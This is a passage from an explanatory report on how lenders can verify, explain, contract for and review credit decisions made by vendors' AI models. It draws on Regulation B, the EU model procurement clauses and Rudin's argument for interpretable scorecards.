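The vendor has to turn the whole calculation into additions and multiplications that the proof system can handle, and use lookup tables for steps that don't fit that form. This is manageable for a scorecard, which mostly adds up points. For a language model with billions of weights, it is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed several cheaper methods, which Scaramuzza and colleagues compare:

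| Method | How it works | Cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled proofs (IMMACULATE) | The vendor proves a random share of its results | Orders of magnitude less per request than proving every result | The guarantee is statistical |
| Audit receipts (Arc) | The vendor combines commitments with statistical arguments | Up to 10,000 times faster than methods with hash-based commitments | Receipts get longer as the required confidence rises |
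| Shared calculation (Priveri) | Several parties run the model together and insert test inputs | 22.1 seconds with Llama-2-7B, much cheaper per token than a full proof | The parties must not collude, and the guarantee is statistical |
| Trusted hardware | A protected part of a chip runs the model | Less than a full proof | The lender has to trust the hardware |

Llama-2-7B is an old, small language model, so the 22.1 seconds suggest that even a method that needs less computation would be slow for routine use with a large one. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make most sense for audits on demand. An applicant's dispute would be one such case, because the vendor would have to prove only one score. Sampling seems more realistic for continuous monitoring of thousands of decisions.

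Researchers have also used zero-knowledge proofs to check other claims about a model. One system lets people submit encrypted data and verifies a fairness measure, such as equal approval rates, without revealing the model or the data. It worked with more than 1,000 participants. Another system can prove facts about the training data, which could show whether a vendor used copyrighted material.

The proofs confirm a calculation but don't explain the result, and they can't detect wrong data. If the lender mistakenly reported three missed payments instead of one, and the applicant was refused because of it, the vendor could still prove that the approved model had calculated the score correctly from the data it received.

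## How can a deployer connect its legal duties to a vendor's model?

A lender can list the questions it must legally answer about a refusal and the evidence each answer needs. Before using a model, it can check that someone will be able to supply that evidence. Most of it comes from the lender's own files. The main exception is evidence of how the applicant's data lowered the score, which the lender can get only from the vendor or by testing the model.

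| Question about the refused loan | Evidence | Who holds it | How the lender can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data did the decision use? | The application, the values sent and any data the vendor added | The lender, and the vendor for data it added | Compare the values with the applicant's documents |
| How did the data count? | The points on a scorecard, or tested reasons for this score | The vendor | Change the inputs named as reasons and rerun the same version |
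| What role did the model play? | The score, the cut-off, other rules and what the loan officer did | The lender | Count how often officers depart from the score |
| What would have changed the result? | An altered application that passes | Anyone who can query the version that decided | Run the altered application |
| Who can review the refusal? | A named person with the authority to reverse it | The lender | Count how many reviews change the decision |

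Few laws ask all five questions. Regulation B requires the principal reasons but no review, and the CJEU only suggested counterfactuals as one way to explain a decision. The lender should therefore mark the questions that are compulsory where it operates, then see which sources can answer them:

| Question | Lender's own records | Model card | Outside explanation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Yes, except data the vendor added | No | No | No |
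| How did they count? | No | Only in general | Partly, if the lender can query the model | Shows whether reasons are usually right |
| What role did the model play? | Yes | No | No | Shows the pattern across many cases |
| What would have changed the result? | No | No | Yes, if the lender can query the model | No |
| Who can review it? | Yes | No | No | Shows whether reviews ever change anything |

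A lender may be unable to answer some questions about a decision without the vendor's help. If the vendor adds data from its own files and doesn't share that data with the lender, the lender can't tell the applicant which data counted. If the lender also can't submit altered applications, it can't work out the reasons for the decision or a counterfactual.

### What to put in the contract

The best public starting point is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are a working document for public buyers and aren't the Commission's official position, but Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private organisations can use them too.

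| What the lender needs | What the EU clauses provide | What the lender should add |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Nothing; the contract automatically covers new versions | A version number with every score, and continued access to old versions |
| Notice of changes | Updated documents after a "substantial modification" | Advance notice of any change that could alter a score |
| Reasons | Optional help with explaining a decision, on request | Reason codes with every score |
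| Audit rights | One audit per calendar year, or in relation to a substantial modification | The right to query the audited version |
| Help with disputes | Covered by the same optional help | A deadline in days |

A reason code is a short code, returned with a score, that stands for a stock sentence such as "too many missed payments".

Under the EU clauses, a modification is substantial only if the vendor didn't foresee it in its initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the contract or changes the system's purpose. A routine update could push some applicants below the cut-off without meeting that definition.

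Under Regulation B's time limits, an applicant may wait up to 90 days after a refusal to get reasons. Old versions of the model should stay available for at least that long, and preferably much longer, since court cases can take years. A vendor that builds on another company's language model may be unable to promise this, because that company decides when to retire the model. The vendor's deadline for helping the lender should be well under the 30 days an American lender has to answer an applicant's request for reasons.

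The optional clause on explanations is the most valuable part for the lender. It requires the vendor to provide all the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, and lets the buyer share this with the person affected as far as necessary. Without that permission, a lender might know the reason for a low score but be barred by confidentiality from disclosing it. The clause also covers source code and training data, which many vendors will refuse to hand over. A lender that has to compromise could give up access to the source code in return for reason codes and the right to rerun old applications.

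The clauses also require the vendor to deliver the technical documentation, which the AI Act doesn't entitle deployers to see. By default, the vendor can't charge extra for this work, except for audits. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the vendor's time, but owes the vendor no fee if the audit shows that the vendor broke the contract.

The EU model clauses leave some of the most important details blank. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, procurement law specialist Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the article on accuracy an "empty shell" because the annex that should set the required levels contains none. The clauses also leave the annex on transparency for the parties to complete. A lender could use that annex to specify what the reason codes must cover and how the lender will test them.

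The Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association, has published model contract clauses for AI in two versions, one favouring the customer and the other the supplier. *More model contractual AI clauses*, by Sanchez-Graells, explains that the customer's version requires the supplier to provide, on request, information about the logic behind an individual output and the features that contributed most to the system's output. He reads the part about features as covering the model in general, so a lender should change the wording to "this applicant's score". The supplier's version has no clause on explanations, and a small lender buying a standard product may be offered terms closer to that version.

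### What to record when the decision is made

The lender should save enough on the day of the refusal for someone else to reconstruct it. For the applicant who scored 540 in the earlier example, the file would contain:

- the applicant's documents and the values taken from them: an income of 30,000, a debt ratio of 50% and two missed payments
- any values the lender filled in and any data the vendor returned
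- the model's version number, its settings and the time of the request
- the score of 540 and the reason codes
- the cut-off of 620 and any other rules the lender applied
- what the loan officer considered besides the score
- the notice sent to the applicant

The vendor's logs may not be an adequate substitute. The European Commission clauses require a system to log events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and these events needn't include every score. The vendor must keep the logs under its control until the contract ends and then hand them over, but real-time access is optional.

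Generating the reasons immediately is also safer, even where applicants have to request them, because the model may change before they do. This costs little with a conventional credit model, but if the vendor of a language model charges for each query, the lender may prefer to rely on a contractual right to rerun the application later.

Keeping bank statements for years creates a privacy risk. The lender could delete them once the periods for complaints and legal claims have passed. If the applicant has confirmed the values extracted from the statements, the lender could delete the statements sooner and keep only those values.

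### Testing the reasons before use

The Federal Reserve guidance says banks generally validate a model before its first use, and that internal staff or outsiders can validate a vendor's product. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should give more attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The guidance also says that measures of interpretability, or comparisons with other models, may be more practical than examining a model's theory. A lender can apply the same approach to reason codes.

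*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* breaks any such test into three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The lender should make all three choices before it sees any results.

Suppose the deployer picks 300 past refusals at random. In each, it changes the input named as the main reason to a value typical of approved applicants and records how much the score rises. It then does the same for every other input. The reason code passes if the named input produces the largest rise.

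The lender should check the results for each group, because the codes can have a high overall success rate and still fail often for one group. Suppose 276 of the 300 codes pass, a success rate of 92%, but 18 of the 24 failures concern the 60 self-employed applicants in the sample. The codes are then wrong for 30% of self-employed applicants and 2.5% of everyone else. In that case, the lender should stop using the codes for self-employed applicants until the vendor has fixed the problem.

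If 1% of all codes were wrong, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The lender should also change inputs in pairs to catch problems that trigger the same deduction. It needs to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Reviewing a contested refusal

A reviewer should start by checking the applicant's data. Suppose the applicant shows that their debt ratio was 35%, not 50%. The lender reruns the application on the version of the model that made the decision, and the score rises from 540 to 585. The refusal may stand, because the score is still below the cut-off of 620. But the original reasons were based on the wrong debt ratio, so the lender should send new ones.

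The reviewer can then consider facts the model didn't have, such as a contract for a better-paid job. To do this well, they need to know what the score already includes. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to combine that with the score themselves, but many may not know that the score leaves it out. A loan officer who doesn't know whether a score reflects job security could count job security twice or not at all.

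The reviewer also needs the power to reverse the refusal. The European Commission clauses require a system that lets staff disregard or override its output and helps them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The lender has to give reviewers the time and authority to reconsider cases. If 200 reviews in a row confirm the original decision, the lender should find out whether reviewers are really doing so.

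An error in one file may affect others, so if the vendor's software misread a bank transfer, the lender should search its records for similar transfers and report the fault. Under the clauses, a vendor with reason to believe that its system doesn't comply with the contract must correct the system immediately.

### Rudin's case for readable models

A lender can avoid much of this work by using a scorecard it can read. Rudin (2019) argues that organisations should use such models for important decisions instead of trying to explain complex ones.

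Her main argument is that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simpler model that imitates the original agrees with it in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is among them.

An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different factors. ProPublica, a news organisation, built a simple model of COMPAS that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history, so the imitation couldn't show what COMPAS used.

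This argument is strong against imitations but weaker against counterfactuals. If the lender reruns a rejected application with a higher income and the model approves it, the lender can truthfully say that the higher income would have changed that decision, however complex the model is. Rudin instead objects that counterfactuals don't help a decision-maker combine the score with outside information.

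She also points out that complicated scores are more prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share is 73% for exactly 130 entries and 11% for twelve, the number of criteria in SCHUFA's new score.

### How much accuracy would a lender lose?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting these led to significant improvements. The most accurate models were simple ones. Rudin, who has also worked on financial risk, writes that she has never found an important decision that required a completely opaque model.

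Her evidence makes a small loss plausible for credit records but doesn't establish how large the loss would be for a particular lender. The evidence comes largely from her own projects and predates newer methods for tabular data. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) are more willing to accept a trade-off. In *Managing explanations*, published in a Bank for International Settlements series, they suggest that regulators could allow complex models that are hard to explain if these perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards.

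A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using its own scorecard instead of the vendor's model. Suppose it tests both on 10,000 past borrowers. They disagree on 600 borrowers, and the vendor's model is correct for 350 of those and the scorecard for 250. The scorecard therefore makes 100 more mistakes, which lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

The cost depends on the kind of mistake. If the scorecard approves 100 more people who default, the lender loses €400,000, at €4,000 each. If it refuses 100 more people who would have repaid, the lender loses €40,000 in profit, at €400 each, and those people miss out on a loan they could have afforded.

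This test should use borrowers who took out their loans before the lender started using the vendor's score. Otherwise the data would leave out the people the vendor's model had rightly rejected, and the scorecard would look better than it is.

Rudin proposes that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report the accuracy of interpretable ones. A lender could ask its vendor for that comparison without any change in the law.

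The choice is narrower for text and images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks such models can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. A scorecard can't score a raw letter from an employer, but it can use facts that a language model extracts from the letter, such as the salary and the type of contract. The applicant can see and dispute these facts, though the lender loses any other information in the letter.

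### Constrained scorecards

A computer can design a scorecard under rules that keep it readable. It might have to use whole numbers of points, ensure that a higher income never lowers the score, and include only a few criteria. Rudin describes methods that choose the model with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of terms

The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter model. If λ is 0.01, a new criterion must reduce the error rate by more than one percentage point to be included. Suppose a scorecard with five criteria misclassifies 12% of borrowers. A sixth criterion that reduced this to 11.4% would be left out, but one that reduced it to 10.5% would be included.

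A scorecard can also list a combined effect on its own line. If it lists the earlier 30-point deduction for high debt together with missed payments this way, nobody has to decide how to divide the deduction between the two inputs.

Finding the best scorecard can be computationally hard, and the designers need to know the field. Rudin concedes that many organisations don't have staff who can do this. They could buy a scorecard instead. A vendor that wants to keep the full table secret could return only the points each applicant received, although a customer with enough applications could reconstruct much of the table.

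### Why reason codes still need testing

Reason codes let a lender keep a complex model and still receive reasons with each score. They are often the most practical compromise, but they can be wrong or incomplete.

The vendor may not know the lender's cut-off or its other rules, so the codes explain a low score but not necessarily the refusal. The main reason can also depend on the reference case, so the lender should ask which case the vendor uses.

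A fixed list of codes may also lack the right reason, and an American lender can't substitute the closest entry. If the vendor's model penalises frequent overdrafts and the nearest code is "insufficient income", a notice that gives that reason will be false even though the software worked as designed.

### When to turn a model down

A lender shouldn't use a model to refuse people if it can't get an answer that the law requires it to give. Suppose an American lender buys a score without reason codes, and the vendor looks up the applicant's record itself, so the lender can't test how changes to an application would affect the score. The lender then has no reliable way to find the principal reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B has no exception for this.

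Insurance supervisors take a similar view. Guidance from their international association, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model have limitations. Under the guidance, insurers could also use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones.

A missing answer isn't always a reason to decline to use the model. A lender may still meet the CJEU's standard if it has accurate, tested reasons but can't compute a counterfactual. If an answer is missing only because the lender didn't save its records, it should fix its record-keeping.

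Turning models down has drawbacks. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, warns that strictly applying existing model-risk rules would effectively prohibit the most advanced AI models and deprive banks of potentially better tools. Many firms would be affected. In a 2024 survey cited in Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, half of UK financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because third parties had supplied the models. A lender that insists on reason codes and fixed versions will have fewer vendors to choose from and may pay more. Some applicants could also lose out, if a complex model would have rated them as reliable when a scorecard didn't.

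The lender can reduce these burdens by limiting what the model does. It could use the opaque score only to approve people quickly, and send everyone else to a scorecard or a loan officer who doesn't see the score. Refusals would then be based on reasons the lender can give. The lender would still have to check whether the model gives some groups quick approval more often than others, and whether equally reliable applicants fare worse in the slower process.

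A lender making ordinary consumer loans based on credit records has a strong case for rejecting an unexplainable model, because a scorecard is a realistic alternative and the lender can measure what it would lose by switching. A lender that depends on letters or bank statements has more to lose by giving up the language model entirely, so it would do better to use the model to extract facts and make the decision with rules it can read.
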